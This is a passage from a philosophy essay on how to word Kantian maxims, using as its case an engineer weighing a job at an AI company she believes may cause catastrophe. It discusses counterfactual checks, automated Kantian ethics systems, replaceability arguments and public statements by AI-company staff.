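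Allen Wood gives a well-known example in *Kant's Ethical Thought* (1999). A man who needs money decides to get it by making a false promise to one particular lender, Hildreth Milton Flitcraft, and only on Tuesday, August 21. If this maxim were a law, it would affect only promises made to Flitcraft on that day. Lending would carry on as usual, unlike in Kant's example, and the man would apparently get his money.

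A Kantian can reply that Flitcraft would know about the law too. Kant's imagined lenders know what needy borrowers do, so Flitcraft would likewise know that anyone who asked him for a loan that Tuesday was lying. He would refuse, and the plan would fail. This seems right, but the reply works only because the liar needs Flitcraft to trust him. The engineer's plan doesn't depend on anyone's ignorance. Even if the company knew for certain that she would accept a job offer this month, it would still make one, though perhaps at a lower salary.

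### Names and dates

There is a better reason for removing the agent's own name. Paul Guyer, another Kant scholar, imagines a bank robber who restricts his maxim to red-haired people called Ignatz MacGillicuddy, and to banks that lie northeast of his house and are open at five on a Thursday. The circumstances in a maxim are supposed to separate the occasions when the agent will act from those when he won't. MacGillicuddy has the same name on every occasion, so including it doesn't help separate them and he can leave it out. The engineer can drop her name from Wording 4 for the same reason. But this argument doesn't remove the month, because the month changes.

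*Formulating Maxims* uses Wood's examples to defend a broader rule that maxims should not contain specifics such as names, dates and times. The rule excludes both Wording 4 and the promise to Flitcraft, but it is easy to evade. The engineer could describe herself as someone with two physics degrees, a scar on her left thumb and a grandmother from Trieste. That description probably fits nobody else, and it contains no personal name or date.

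The rule against names and dates also excludes some innocent details. A man who visits his father's grave every 3 March has a date in his maxim. He could replace it with "the anniversary of my father's death", which is better because it gives his reason for choosing the day. So it seems more useful to ask whether a detail plays any part in the agent's reasoning than whether it is a name or a date.

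### Would she act differently without it?

The counterfactual check prevents this by allowing a detail into a maxim only if the agent would act differently without it. An answer on the website AskPhilosophers uses questions of this kind to find the maxim of a mother who steals to feed her child. Her maxim depends on what she would have done in other situations, such as whether she would have gone to a soup kitchen or picked berries. It need not be the broadest one, stealing, or the most detailed one, which might mention ten dollars, a blonde six-year-old and a Wednesday. If she would have stolen even if the child had not been hungry, her maxim is closer to theft for profit.

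Mandle (2023) argues in *Maxims* that we should understand maxims as causal laws that explain the actions we hold people responsible for. If that is right, it supports the check, because a detail that makes no difference to what someone does cannot help explain why she does it.

The engineer can apply the check to each detail in turn. She should drop her name from the maxim, since she would have signed even if she had a different name. She should also drop the month if she would accept the same offer later. If she wouldn't, because her savings run out in four weeks and she would have to take other work, she should replace the month with her shortage of money.

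The pay probably stays in the maxim. If she would turn the job down at a third of the salary, money is part of her purpose. But if she would take it at any salary she could live on, because the work fascinates her, her purpose is mainly the work.

To check whether her belief that someone else would take the job belongs in her maxim, she has to imagine learning that nobody else could do it and that the company would abandon the project without her. If she would then refuse, the belief guides her decision and belongs in her maxim, as in Wording 2 (replaceable). If she would take the job anyway, the belief does not belong there, even if she often mentions it to her friends. She is then willing to help build a system that she believes may cause a catastrophe, for the pay and the work, whether or not anyone would replace her.

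The check also explains why the man on the night shift seemed honest and the gunman did not. The man on the night shift would change his hours if the trains filled up, so his condition about other people's habits guides what he does. The gunman would shoot for the same sum next week or under any other name, so the date and name in his maxim don't guide him.

But the engineer's answers are only guesses about herself, and she has a motive to flatter herself. Her past behaviour is some evidence. If she has never checked whether there were other good candidates, she probably isn't relying on there being any.

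The engineer would also sign if the system were safe, so the danger makes no difference to what she does. Taken literally, the check would therefore remove the danger from her maxim. That would be a bad reason for leaving it out, because people often know of a serious objection to what they are doing and go ahead anyway. The check is more reliable for details that an agent adds in her own favour.

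It can fail even there. *Maxims and Morally Relevant Descriptions* (2010), a blog post, quotes an example from the British philosopher Derek Parfit's book *On What Matters*. A thief steals a woman's wallet while she sits in a white dress, eating strawberries and finishing Spinoza's *Ethics*. He is a whimsical kleptomaniac, and his maxim really is to steal in exactly these circumstances whenever he can. He would have left her alone if she had been wearing blue. Every detail therefore passes the check, and he can still will the maxim as a law because hardly anyone will ever be in a position to act on it.

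Korsgaard's view that the formula tests a person's reasons may help here, because a white dress doesn't look like a reason for stealing. If the thief has a further reason, such as amusement, his principle may be the much broader one of stealing whenever it amuses him. But Parfit stipulates that the thief really is acting on the narrow maxim. To reject that maxim anyway, a Kantian has to say which considerations can count as reasons, and the counterfactual check doesn't settle that.

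Parfit proposes setting aside the thief's maxim and describing the act by its morally relevant facts, perhaps that he is stealing from someone no richer than himself merely for amusement. The blog post's objection is that this takes moral relevance for granted, so the formula can no longer be the most basic principle of morality. A commenter replies that a Kantian could accept some notion of moral salience as basic without embarrassment.

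### Exceptions for oneself

In the first section of the *Groundwork*, Kant describes a tendency to rationalize against duty, in which people argue against its strict laws, question whether those laws are so strict, and try to make them fit their own wishes. He thinks this is partly why ordinary people need moral philosophy, even though they can already tell right from wrong.

In the second section, Kant says that when we break a duty, we want the opposite of our maxim to remain the law, while "making an exception to it for ourselves (or just for this once)". We do not will that everyone should act on our maxim. Wording 4 contains both kinds of exception, one for herself in "I, the person with my name" and one for just this once in "this month".

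Sensen (2014), in *Universalizing as a Moral Demand*, bases his reading of the universal law test on this passage. He uses the contradiction to find out whether someone is exempting himself from a rule that he regards as "objectively necessary", since contradicting oneself, as in a logic exam, is not immoral in itself. A driver may take another route to avoid a traffic jam, but feeling superior to the people waiting does not entitle him to use the emergency lane.

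On this reading, the engineer should ask whether she thinks people in general ought to refuse to build systems they believe may cause a catastrophe. If she does, adding her name and the month to her maxim does not make it pass, because those details only describe the exception she is making.

This is a good answer to a hypocrite, but an engineer who sincerely thinks there is no such rule is not exempting herself from it. Sensen grants that people must first find out which rules are necessary, and he uses Kant's two kinds of contradiction to identify them. But people have to word a maxim before they can check it for a contradiction, and that wording can also be too narrow.

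Sensen also considers the common reply that only a person's most general principles count as maxims. A tennis player would then test "I want to develop my talents" rather than his plan to play at ten on Sundays, and maxims could not include names or dates. Sensen finds this reply promising but notes that Kant himself often states narrower maxims. He also worries that philosophers who adjust the procedure to produce the results they already want are no longer guided by Kant's principle.

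### "Only evaluation work"

Few real candidates would put their own names in a maxim. An engineer is more likely to tell herself that she will work only at the most careful company, or that she will do only evaluation work, which means testing systems for dangerous behaviour instead of making them more powerful. Unlike her name, these details are obviously connected to the danger, but they can still be excuses.

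Suppose the company offers her evaluation work and then, a week before she starts, asks her to help train the system instead, at the same salary. If she would withdraw, "only evaluation work" is an honest part of her maxim. If she would complain but accept, the phrase only describes the job she expects to get, since she would have joined without that condition. Or she might refuse the change now but accept it after two years, when she had friends at the company and a mortgage. Her honest maxim would then be to start in evaluation and later do whatever work the company assigns her.

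Her reason for the condition matters too. She might refuse to help train the system only because she finds that work dull. The condition would still pass the counterfactual check, but it would belong to a maxim about interesting work, so it would be no evidence that she was trying to reduce the danger.

The same questions apply to "only at the most careful company." If she wouldn't try to move when a competitor became more careful, the phrase describes her employer rather than setting a condition for working there. If she would still join the least reckless company when all of them were reckless, she cares about how the company ranks, and she should not word her maxim as though she required it to be safe.

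Kant's remark about exceptions also suggests asking whether she would accept the same detail from someone else. Suppose an engineer at a company she distrusts tells her that he does only evaluation work. If she thinks this is a poor excuse, she has to find a difference between their cases other than that one of them is hers. For example, her company might act on its evaluators' findings while his ignores them. Her maxim should then include the condition that her company acts on those findings, and she should be willing to leave if it stops doing so.

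Adding a detail after a first wording has failed doesn't prove that someone is cheating. The man on the night shift probably noticed his real condition only when the broader wording gave a silly result. If the engineer would keep to the detail even when it went against her interests, that would be better evidence of honesty. She could tell her manager before signing that she will resign if the company moves her to other work, which would make the condition harder to forget later.

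An honest detail does not guarantee that the maxim passes. Good evaluations might help the company release a dangerous system sooner, and the engineer may know this. Her maxim would then be accurate, but she would still need to test it.

### Testing one adoption at a time

In *Maxim Tokens and Maxim Types*, the philosopher Samuel Kahn distinguishes a type of maxim, such as "I will tell a lying promise in order to get some ready money," from its tokens, the particular occasions when someone adopts it. In his example, Kat adopts this maxim when she is behind on her rent, gives it up during years on a religious commune, and adopts it again after her guru dies. Another person, Mat, adopts it to avoid losing his car. These are three tokens of one type, and Kahn argues that the categorical imperative applies to each token separately, which might seem to make narrowing easier.

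Kahn bases this on Kant's principle that people have a duty to do something only if they can do it. Leona can usually run to a pond and rescue a child, but today she has given blood and would faint on the way. Kahn argues that if duties depended only on the type of maxim, what she can do now would not affect what she ought to do. A defender of testing types could reply that the type might include the circumstance "when I am able to reach the child". Kahn's lying-promise maxim includes no circumstances, which may make the choice between types and tokens look starker than it is.

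If Kahn is right, two people can adopt the same maxim and get different verdicts because their abilities or beliefs differ. For example, one person may judge that she needs new shoes, while another with similar shoes judges that she can wait. Similarly, two engineers could both act on Wording 3 (safer hands) when only one has the skill to make the system safer.

This does not permit Wording 4. Testing this engineer's adoption of a maxim doesn't put her name or the date into the maxim, so the law she has to will is as general as before. But she can now seek an exemption by persuading herself that she has unusual abilities. She also can no longer deduce that her maxim fails from the fact that maxims of its type usually do. On Kahn's view, that fact creates only a presumption that her maxim fails, which she could rebut.

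### Programming the test

Computer scientists who program the test have to state rules that human readers usually leave to common sense. *Automated Kantian Ethics* (Singh, 2022) uses Isabelle, a program that checks and generates logical proofs, together with a logic for stating what is obligatory in a given context. Singh writes a maxim as three parts, (C, A, G): in circumstances C, do act A for goal G. To will the maxim is to do A in every possible situation where C holds. A maxim is effective if the goal comes about when the agent wills the maxim and not otherwise. Singh's test formalizes Korsgaard's practical reading by prohibiting a maxim if it would no longer be effective once everyone willed it.

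The system also needed a rule that the circumstances in a well-formed maxim must not already contain the act or the goal. This excludes "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast". Singh found that the logic becomes inconsistent if the formula applies to such maxims.

The rule doesn't exclude Wording 4, because an offer of a post includes neither the engineer's acceptance nor her pay. Singh concedes in a footnote that a maxim of lying for easy money passes if its circumstances include being named John Doe, although the system should prohibit it. To prevent such narrowing, someone would have to define which circumstances are morally relevant. Singh leaves this to future work, perhaps using machine learning.

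The person who enters the maxim therefore has much control. One of Singh's examples is an AI-operated drone whose maxim is to bomb a factory next to a hospital during a war, to end it soon. If the operator leaves out the hospital, the program tests a different maxim and cannot detect the omission.

Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, deals with names more strictly. Olson's Formula of the Universal Law Logic treats a maxim as an action and a purpose. In the main example, Karli makes a false promise to Jan to get money to travel. The system turns this into a law by replacing names with variables, so that every agent who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to some agent. It would also replace Flitcraft's name with a variable.

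The proof then uses three facts about the world: someone else wants travel money, a promise brings in money only if the other person believes it, and people believe such promises only if nobody breaks them. If Karli's maxim were a law, someone would make a false promise, so nobody would believe such promises and Karli's would not get her the money. But by acting on her maxim, she also wills that her promise get her the money, and this is the contradiction.

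The third fact is much too strong, since people go on trusting each other after a few broken promises. Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional failures and plans to add terms such as "few" and "most". If a single false promise destroys all trust, even a narrow maxim that allows only a very rare kind of lie fails the test, but only because the program models human trust unrealistically.

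Replacing names also doesn't prevent narrowing by description, because Olson's rule applies only to symbols for particular things. A programmer who defined "false promise made on a Tuesday in August" as a single kind of action would keep the date.

Olson's maxims cannot yet include circumstances as a separate part. Olson agrees that context matters in moral reasoning but leaves circumstances out because people could tailor them to get the verdict they want. This excludes "when my name is John Doe", but also "when someone in my place would build the system anyway". Wording 2 becomes "I will help build a system I believe may cause catastrophe, in order to get the pay and the work." The engineer could try to define "building what others would build anyway" as a kind of action, but the same method would let people put the date back into a maxim.

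| System | What it stipulates | What happens to Wording 4 | Can it state replaceability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh | The circumstances must not contain the act or the goal | The name and month can stay | Yes, as a circumstance |
| Olson | A maxim has only an action and a purpose, and variables replace names | The circumstances go, and a variable replaces any named company | Not as a circumstance |

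Both systems partly support Anscombe's claim that Kant's rule is useless without stipulations about the relevant description of an act. Both need someone to describe the act first, and neither has a rule for choosing the description. Olson notes that "karli destroys a collection of cells" is a true description of a murder and might pass the test. Vaccarino Bremner quotes the philosopher Jonathan Dancy's objection that the categorical imperative does not act "as a test of whether a consideration is morally relevant".

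"Useless" is too strong, though. Once the user supplies suitable definitions of lies and jokes, Singh's program proves that lying is wrong and that joking is permissible, because a joke can amuse people who don't believe it.

The programs also cannot apply the counterfactual check as the engineer can, because they have only the sentence that someone typed in, which doesn't show what the person would have done in different circumstances. Singh mentions critics who fear that Kant's test would forbid a man to marry a man, because the human race would die out if all men did so. Kantians often reply that the correct maxim begins "When I love a man", not "When I am a man". The counterfactual check supports them, since most men who marry a man would not have married him without loving him. The man can ask himself whether this is true of him, but a program cannot find this out from his maxim.

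## Do the believed risk and "someone else would do it" belong in the maxim?

The engineer's maxim could mention her belief that the system may cause a catastrophe and her belief that someone else would help build it if she refused. People tend to mention the two together, but the danger is a reason against signing, while replaceability is supposed to weaken or remove that reason. The counterfactual check is a poor way to decide whether the danger belongs in her maxim, because she would sign even if the system were safe, so we need another way.

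### A danger she foresees but doesn't want

The engineer wants the pay and the work. She doesn't want a catastrophe and would be glad if the company found a way to make the system safe. So the catastrophe isn't part of her purpose, but since she believes it may happen, the maxim could still include it as one of the circumstances.

There is a reasonable case for leaving it out. Anyone who takes a job foresees many effects that are not among her reasons for taking it. The engineer knows that she will disappoint the runner-up, take up a desk and make the local cafés slightly busier. If her maxim has to include everything she foresees, hardly anyone else will be in the circumstances it describes, and it will be about as narrow as Wording 4 (narrowed).

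Many philosophers also think a harm is morally less serious when someone merely foresees it than when she intends it. MacAskill's *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013) relies on this view to defend some well-paid careers that do harm. It uses two standard cases. In one, someone kills a person to transplant her organs and save five others. In the other, someone bombs an ammunition factory to end a war early, knowing that the bombs will also kill some civilians. The engineer is more like the bomber, who would be glad if the civilians had all gone away for the weekend, than like the first killer, who needs his victim's death.

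But the bomber still has to take the civilian deaths into account. MacAskill accepts that it does not seem right to kill 100 civilians as a side effect of saving 101 others, and he defends the bombing only if the good is large enough compared with the harm. The maxim "When I can shorten a war by destroying a factory, I will destroy it, in order to save lives" would cover both a factory in the desert and a factory next to a school, so the bomber could not use it to ask whether the deaths were worth it. The danger may count less against the engineer's decision because she foresees it without intending it, but that is no reason to leave it out of her maxim.

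Kant's example of the man who refuses to help others supports including the believed risk in the maxim. The man doesn't want other people to suffer, and he didn't cause their hardships. Without those hardships, his maxim would be something like "I will spend my time and money on my own plans, in order to live well", which sounds harmless. Kant's argument works only if the maxim mentions that other people need help and that the man won't give it. So a fact can belong in a maxim even if the agent neither aims at it nor lets it affect what he does.

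The maxim of the false promise also includes something the borrower doesn't aim at, that he will never repay. Someone who wanted to leave foreseen effects out of maxims could reply that this knowledge is part of the borrower's method, because it makes the promise false, while the danger isn't part of how the engineer gets paid. That seems right about the borrower, but the reply doesn't work for the man who refuses to help. His neighbours' hardships aren't part of his method either, though his maxim includes them.

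On Korsgaard's view, the test checks whether a person's reasons are sufficient, which is why the maxim should include the danger. Good pay and interesting work are sufficient reasons for joining a bakery, but the engineer wants to know whether they are sufficient when the work may help cause a catastrophe. She can't find out by testing a maxim that omits the catastrophe. She could include it in an "even though" clause: "When a company offers me well-paid and interesting work, I will take it, even though I believe it may help cause a catastrophe, in order to get the pay and the work."

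This clause also suggests a better counterfactual check, which is to ask whether the engineer would still sign if she thought the danger was greater. Suppose she puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a hundred but would refuse at one in three. Then the size of the risk does affect her decision, and her maxim contains a limit, even if she has never worked out exactly where it is. If no figure would make her refuse, her maxim should say "however likely I believe it is to" instead of "even though I believe it may", and most people would think much worse of that principle.

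She still needs to keep the cafés out of the maxim. A modest rule would be to include any foreseen effect that the agent herself regards as a serious objection to what she is doing. The engineer plainly regards a catastrophe that way. The rule doesn't work for someone who foresees the catastrophe but doesn't care about it, because he sees no objection to include. To put the danger in his maxim, we would have to say what he ought to have regarded as an objection.

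### Four uses of "because"

Suppose the engineer tells her friend, "I'm taking the job because someone else would do it anyway." The friend can't tell from this what the engineer's maxim is. The engineer might be describing her purpose, the circumstances in which she acts, or a condition that removes an objection. She might also be giving an excuse that had no part in her decision.

| Role of replaceability | The engineer's maxim | If she learned that nobody else could do the work |
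|---|---|---|
| Purpose | "When a rival of mine would otherwise get a post, I will take it, in order to keep him out." | She would lose her reason for taking it |
| Circumstance | Wording 2: "When a system I believe may cause catastrophe would be built anyway by someone in my place, I will help build it, in order to get the pay and the work." | Her maxim would not cover the case |
| Condition that removes an objection | "When a company offers me well-paid and interesting work, I will take it unless my joining would make a catastrophe likelier, in order to get the pay and the work." | She would have to refuse, if her joining would make a catastrophe likelier |
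| Excuse | "When a company offers me well-paid and interesting work, I will take it even if my joining would make a catastrophe likelier, in order to get the pay and the work." | She would sign anyway |

Replaceability is hardly ever a person's purpose in taking a job. A jealous engineer might join to keep a particular rival out, but nobody joins in order to be replaceable. Wording 3 (safer hands) mentions the other candidate, but its purpose is to lower the risk. The other candidate's being less careful is only the circumstance that makes this possible.

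In Wording 2 (replaceable), replaceability is a circumstance. It specifies when the engineer will act, but not why replaceability matters to her. Readers assume the reason is that she thinks her refusal would be pointless. An engineer who preferred projects with plenty of spare staff because she could take long holidays would also fit Wording 2. The maxim also doesn't cover what she would do if she were the only person who could do the work.

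Most honest people who say this probably have the third role in mind. The engineer thinks the one serious objection to the job is that she would make a catastrophe more likely, and she believes this objection doesn't apply because someone else would do the same work. On this reading, replaceability is her evidence that she meets the maxim's condition of not making a catastrophe more likely, rather than part of the maxim itself. The maxim is broader and stricter than Wording 2 because it also covers jobs in which she would make a difference, and requires her to refuse them. She also has to find out whether she is in fact replaceable, which an engineer looking only for an excuse would avoid.

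This maxim makes the moral assumption that the only thing wrong with helping to build a dangerous system is the increase in danger. Someone might think instead that people should not help endanger everyone, whether or not someone else would do it in their place. The engineer can't show that her assumption is correct by putting it in her maxim.

The engineer's excuse may be true, but if she would have signed even if it were false, she should test the maxim in the last row. That maxim is worse than Wording 2 because it includes a willingness to make a catastrophe more likely for the sake of the pay and the work.

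### The argument that it makes no difference

The philosopher Jonathan Glover discussed this kind of reasoning in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. In one of his examples, a scientist working on chemical and biological weapons admits that it would be better if nobody did this work, but says that if he doesn't do it, someone else will.

Glover also discussed a different claim, that one person's contribution is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are about to eat lunch. Each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. Nobody would notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit can say that he has harmed no one, but the villagers have lost their lunch. The engineer could likewise say that she will write only a tiny part of the system, and the bandits show why that is a poor defence. Whether her part is tiny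 also doesn't depend on whether anyone could replace her, so this claim can't support "someone else would do it".

MacAskill defends it in detail, starting with charity work. He imagines a graduate, Sophie, who would save ten lives a week as a charity worker, while the next candidate would save nine. Sophie makes a difference of one life a week by taking the job, because the other nine people would have lived anyway.

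MacAskill applies the same reasoning to a harmful job. Sophie can work as an engineer for a petrochemical company, whose emissions speed up climate change. If she declines, someone else will take the post and the company will emit about as much carbon dioxide as before. Taking the job makes nobody worse off and some people better off, since she would give much of her salary to charity. She might even emit a little less than a typical engineer would. MacAskill argues that if the people whom climate change harms most understood all this, every one of them would ask her to take the job.

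This strong argument shows that replaceability can be a real reason. If the people in danger would want the engineer to sign, her belief that someone else would take the job looks like much more than an excuse.

But Sophie's maxim is roughly "When someone else would do at least as much harm in a well-paid post, I will take it, in order to give much of the pay to people who need it." Under Wording 2, the engineer keeps the money. MacAskill warns against confusing a person who joins a company for selfish reasons with one who joins it to be a philanthropist. He is also asking which career a person has most altruistic reason to choose, not whether she may take a job she wants. Sophie's donations make the job a good choice, while replaceability only answers the charge that she is harming people.

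MacAskill doesn't extend the defence to hit men, concentration camp guards, drug dealers or child traffickers. He thinks a morally sensitive person could hardly bring herself to do such work and would discredit philanthropy if she did. He also thinks there are much stronger moral reasons against it that don't depend on consequences.

It isn't obvious what these further reasons are. If another killer would take the contract, the victim is no worse off, and MacAskill used that reasoning to clear the petrochemical engineer. Unlike the engineer, a hit man intends the death. But so does Jim in an example by the philosopher Bernard Williams, and MacAskill accepts that Jim should kill one person who would die anyway in order to save nineteen others. Perhaps Jim's killing is justified only because it saves the nineteen. If so, replaceability alone doesn't justify a killing, and a hit man who kept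 his fee would have no other justification.

### Whether anyone would take the job

MacAskill assumes that the post will be filled because well-paid jobs are competitive. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation he co-founded, used the same idea in its early advice and later regretted oversimplifying it. Its 2015 article *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* warned that when someone turns down a skilled job, the employer often leaves it empty because there is no suitable substitute. The organisation apologised for having sometimes suggested that a person's direct impact is typically near zero, and for using this as a partial defence of potentially harmful jobs.

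The argument shows only that someone's true impact is smaller than it looks, and 80,000 Hours points out that it could still be large. If the engineer appeared to do a lot of harm and her true impact were half of that, she would still be doing a lot of harm.

Suppose, using invented figures, that if she refused there would be a 30 per cent chance that the company would leave the post empty and a 70 per cent chance that it would hire someone who did nine-tenths as much as she would. By accepting, she adds the whole contribution of the post in the first case and a tenth of it in the second. On average she adds 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 37 per cent of what the post contributes to the project. If the post contributes to the danger in the same proportion, "hardly any difference" would be quite wrong.

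Employers also try to hire the best candidate. MacAskill allows for this in the charity job, where Sophie saves one more life a week than her replacement would. An AI company presumably chooses its engineers the same way. If it offers Sophie the job because she is the best applicant, she will probably get the system built sooner than the runner-up would have, unless she works on making it safer.

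The effect of taking the job also depends on what the runner-up does next. 80,000 Hours mentions that he is free to do useful work elsewhere, which makes the overall effect hard to calculate. Suppose the engineer would work outside AI if she refused. If she accepts and the runner-up becomes a schoolteacher, she has only changed which of them works in AI. But if he joins a rival AI company, she may have added one engineer to the field.

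The engineer may still be replaceable, but she needs evidence about this particular post. 80,000 Hours suggests asking the employer what it would do if it couldn't hire her. If her maxim has the "unless" clause, she should refuse the job when the answer suggests that she isn't replaceable. With Wording 2, she can be acting on her maxim even if she sincerely but wrongly believes that she is replaceable, because a maxim can rest on a false belief.

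### George and the zealous replacement

Suppose she has asked, and the post really would be filled. In 1973, Bernard Williams described a chemist in nearly this position. As MacAskill retells the example, a factory that makes chemical weapons offers a job to George, who is deeply opposed to such weapons. He learns that if he refuses, the factory will hire someone far more zealous, who will advance production far more than he would.

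George could act on a maxim very close to Wording 3. His replacement would be worse than he is, so he has a better case for accepting the job than the engineer has under Wording 2, where the replacement is about the same. Williams still thought that George's commitments give him a strong reason to refuse. A person acts with integrity when she acts in line with her deepest commitments, and George would be spending his working life on something that violates his.

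MacAskill grants that Williams is right about George but thinks many people are unlike George. Some have no deep commitment against the industry they are joining, and others have one that rests on a mistake. For example, a climate campaigner might feel hostile to working for a petrochemical company because people who do so usually make climate change worse. If she could reduce climate change by working there and giving her salary away, her hostility would hinder what she really cares about. MacAskill thinks integrity would then require her to revise that attitude. He mentions Friedrich Engels, who worked in a job he hated at a capitalist firm to pay for Karl Marx's research.

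Whether this works for the engineer depends on how she would state her commitment. If it is "I want fewer catastrophes", then refusing a job that someone worse will take may well be a mistake. If it is "I will not help build things that endanger everyone", then refusing is not a mistake, even if the system gets built. The second commitment is about her own actions, so facts about the other candidate can't show that it is mistaken. It is also closer to Kant, since a maxim is a principle about one's own action.

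This doesn't show that the engineer must refuse. Williams's example gives a reason to refuse only to someone who already has George's commitments, but the universal law test is supposed to apply also to an engineer who has never minded dangerous work.

MacAskill's other historical example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. His case supports Wording 3 better than Wording 2. Schindler deliberately ran his factories less efficiently than a replacement would have, so he contributed less to the war effort. An engineer hired by an AI company for her skill who does her best does the opposite, unless her job is to make the system safer.

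### What people at AI companies say

People who work at AI companies, or have just left, have recently written about both the danger and the likelihood that others would go ahead. A public statement is weak evidence of the writer's maxim, but we can ask which wording of the maxim it most resembles.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years of research on training AI models there and at OpenAI. In his announcement, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he wrote that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but believe nobody else will act responsibly, so "they must do it themselves, despite the risk". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) summarises the theory he was describing, which is that Anthropic has the best chance of working out how to build very powerful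 AI safely if no rival will be as responsible.

This resembles Wording 3. Its circumstances include the less careful alternative, its purpose is safety, and "despite the risk" is the kind of "even though" clause the engineer needed. But this is Coxon's account of his former colleagues, given while he was criticising them, and they might put it differently.

Coxon also asked researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway". This is closer to Wording 2, but he mentions no purpose, so the phrase could equally be a condition or an excuse. It could also mean either that another engineer would take this post or that a different company would build a similar system if this one stopped. The first could be true and the second false if, for example, only one company could build the system and it had plenty of applicants. An engineer who relies on the first claim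 has to know about the job market, while one who relies on the second has to know about the whole industry and still has not shown whether her own work makes a difference.

Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was right about the danger. Hubinger leads a team at Anthropic that tests how its methods for alignment, or getting AI systems to do what people intend, could fail. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, and said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. According to Hindustan Times, he added that he thinks the risk from present models is low, and that he worries about systems that arise when AI improves itself.

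In his posts, Hubinger states a belief about risk but doesn't give his reason for staying, so the posts match none of the four wordings. Attributing Wording 2 to him would be unfair. His job is to look for faults in safety methods, which would fit Wording 3 at least as well, but he didn't give that as his reason either.

His colleague Samuel Marks, writing in a personal capacity, thinks developers continue partly because of commercial incentives and partly because they believe they are racing against less responsible developers, who would misuse the technology or build it less safely. The first reason resembles the purpose in Wording 2, and the second resembles the circumstance in Wording 3. Marks was describing developers as a group, but both reasons could also move a single person. An engineer in that position should ask which reason would be enough on its own. If she would leave once the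 salary fell, however careless the competition was, then lowering the risk is at most part of her purpose.

*A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) gives a fuller account of safer-hands reasoning. Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 and left about three months before he published the letter in November 2026. He writes that the company began from a sincere belief that the world would be better off if the people developing advanced AI understood its risks and would make sacrifices to avoid them, and that this belief was much of the reason he joined. Unlike Coxon and Marks, he describes his own reasons, which are close to Wording 3.

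Zarkesh came to doubt the reasoning, though not his colleagues' sincerity. If a company is more careful than its rivals, there is an altruistic case for keeping it ahead, which makes it easier to justify compromises on safety for that purpose. The maxim's purpose can gradually change from "in order to lower the risk" to "in order to keep the more careful company in front", and someone can achieve the second purpose while the risk goes up. Zarkesh believes Anthropic did speed up the race, though he also credits it with real sacrifices, such as delaying the training of its next model.

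His other worry is about the words "someone less careful". An engineer who acts on Wording 3 would lose her justification if her rivals turned out to be just as careful as she is, so she has a motive to keep thinking badly of them. Zarkesh says that both the company and the people in it have this incentive, and that people who become less cynical about others become less comfortable with their own work. He says he did not realize how motivated his own reasoning was until he had left the company.

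Zarkesh's letter is one person's account, and someone who has resigned also has a motive to think he was right to leave. But the problem he describes doesn't depend on his being right about Anthropic. The counterfactual check can confirm that an engineer would leave if she came to believe her company's rivals were equally careful, but she may never come to believe it, whatever they do. She could reduce this danger by writing down, before she accepts the job, what a rival would have to do to change her mind.

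## Must the agent know what matters morally before wording the maxim?

Kant's formula doesn't explain why a man who foresees a catastrophe but doesn't care about it ought to mention it in his maxim. Barbara Herman accepts this, and argues in *The Practice of Moral Judgment* (1993) that people need some moral knowledge before they can use the universal law test.

Herman calls this knowledge the rules of moral salience. O'Neill quotes her account of them in the essay on Anscombe. People typically learn the rules in childhood, but not as facts about the world or as instructions for particular activities. Someone who has learned them well is alert to what Herman calls "moral danger" and knows that some kinds of action need a moral justification beforehand.

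Parents who tell a child "That's hers" or "You're hurting him" are teaching rules of this kind. Years later, the child sees a laptop on a café table and notices at once that it belongs to somebody. If she thinks about taking it, her maxim will be about taking another person's property, not about picking up a grey object. Herman holds that the rules supply the descriptions people need to word maxims they can test. The rules don't create duties, so the child still has to find out whether she may take the laptop.

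This answers a good part of Anscombe's objection. An engineer with an ordinary moral upbringing thinks that a possible catastrophe matters morally and that her name and the month do not. She would therefore reject Wording 1 (any job) and Wording 4 (narrowed) as descriptions of what she is doing, before testing either.

### The worker who leaves out the risk

The graduate who never thought about the risk has an honest maxim that passes the test. Herman can say that he made his mistake before he reached the test, by describing his situation badly, and that no test of maxims could make up for that. According to O'Neill, Herman thinks a moral agent must be trained to see situations in terms of their morally significant features.

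He can't learn from the rules of moral salience that the system is dangerous, but they should lead him to pay attention when a colleague mentions a failed safety test. If he heard about the failed test and gave it no thought, something is wrong with his moral training or with his use of it. He is merely ignorant if he had no reason to suspect any danger.

Timmons objects that people can't vet their maxims without knowing which gaps in their knowledge matter. The rules also help with this problem, since a well-trained engineer knows she should find out about the danger.

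### Presumptions and rebuttals

After noticing the danger, the engineer still needs to know what follows from it. Herman addresses this in a later chapter of the same book, which Samuel Kahn examines in *Generating General Duties from the Universalizability Tests*.

On the logical reading of the contradiction, which Herman prefers, every very specific maxim passes the test, though clearly not all of them are permissible. She therefore proposes testing generic maxims instead, which have the form "to do this type of action for this type of reason". A generic maxim represents a general way of justifying something and need not be anyone's actual maxim.

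If the generic maxim "to make a lying promise from self-interest" fails the test, then self-interest does not justify lying promises, and people may not use them as a routine means of getting what they want. Some lying promises might still be justified in another way. Herman calls the result a deliberative presumption, which is a standing reason against a kind of action. Anyone who wants to act against it must rebut it with a different sort of justification. Someone who lies to a Nazi looking for Jews can do this because she isn't lying for her own benefit, but the borrower in Kant's example can't, because his reason is the self-interest that the test rejected.

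This is a better defence against narrowing than a ban on names and dates. The man who lies only to Flitcraft and only on one Tuesday has added two details, but neither justifies lying. He is still lying for his own profit, so the presumption stands.

The generic maxim behind the engineer's decision might be "to put other people's lives at risk from self-interest". This doesn't obviously fail on the logical reading, since we can conceive of a world where everyone does it. A contradiction in will seems more likely, since people who routinely risked each other's lives for pay would threaten the agency of anyone who willed the maxim as a universal law.

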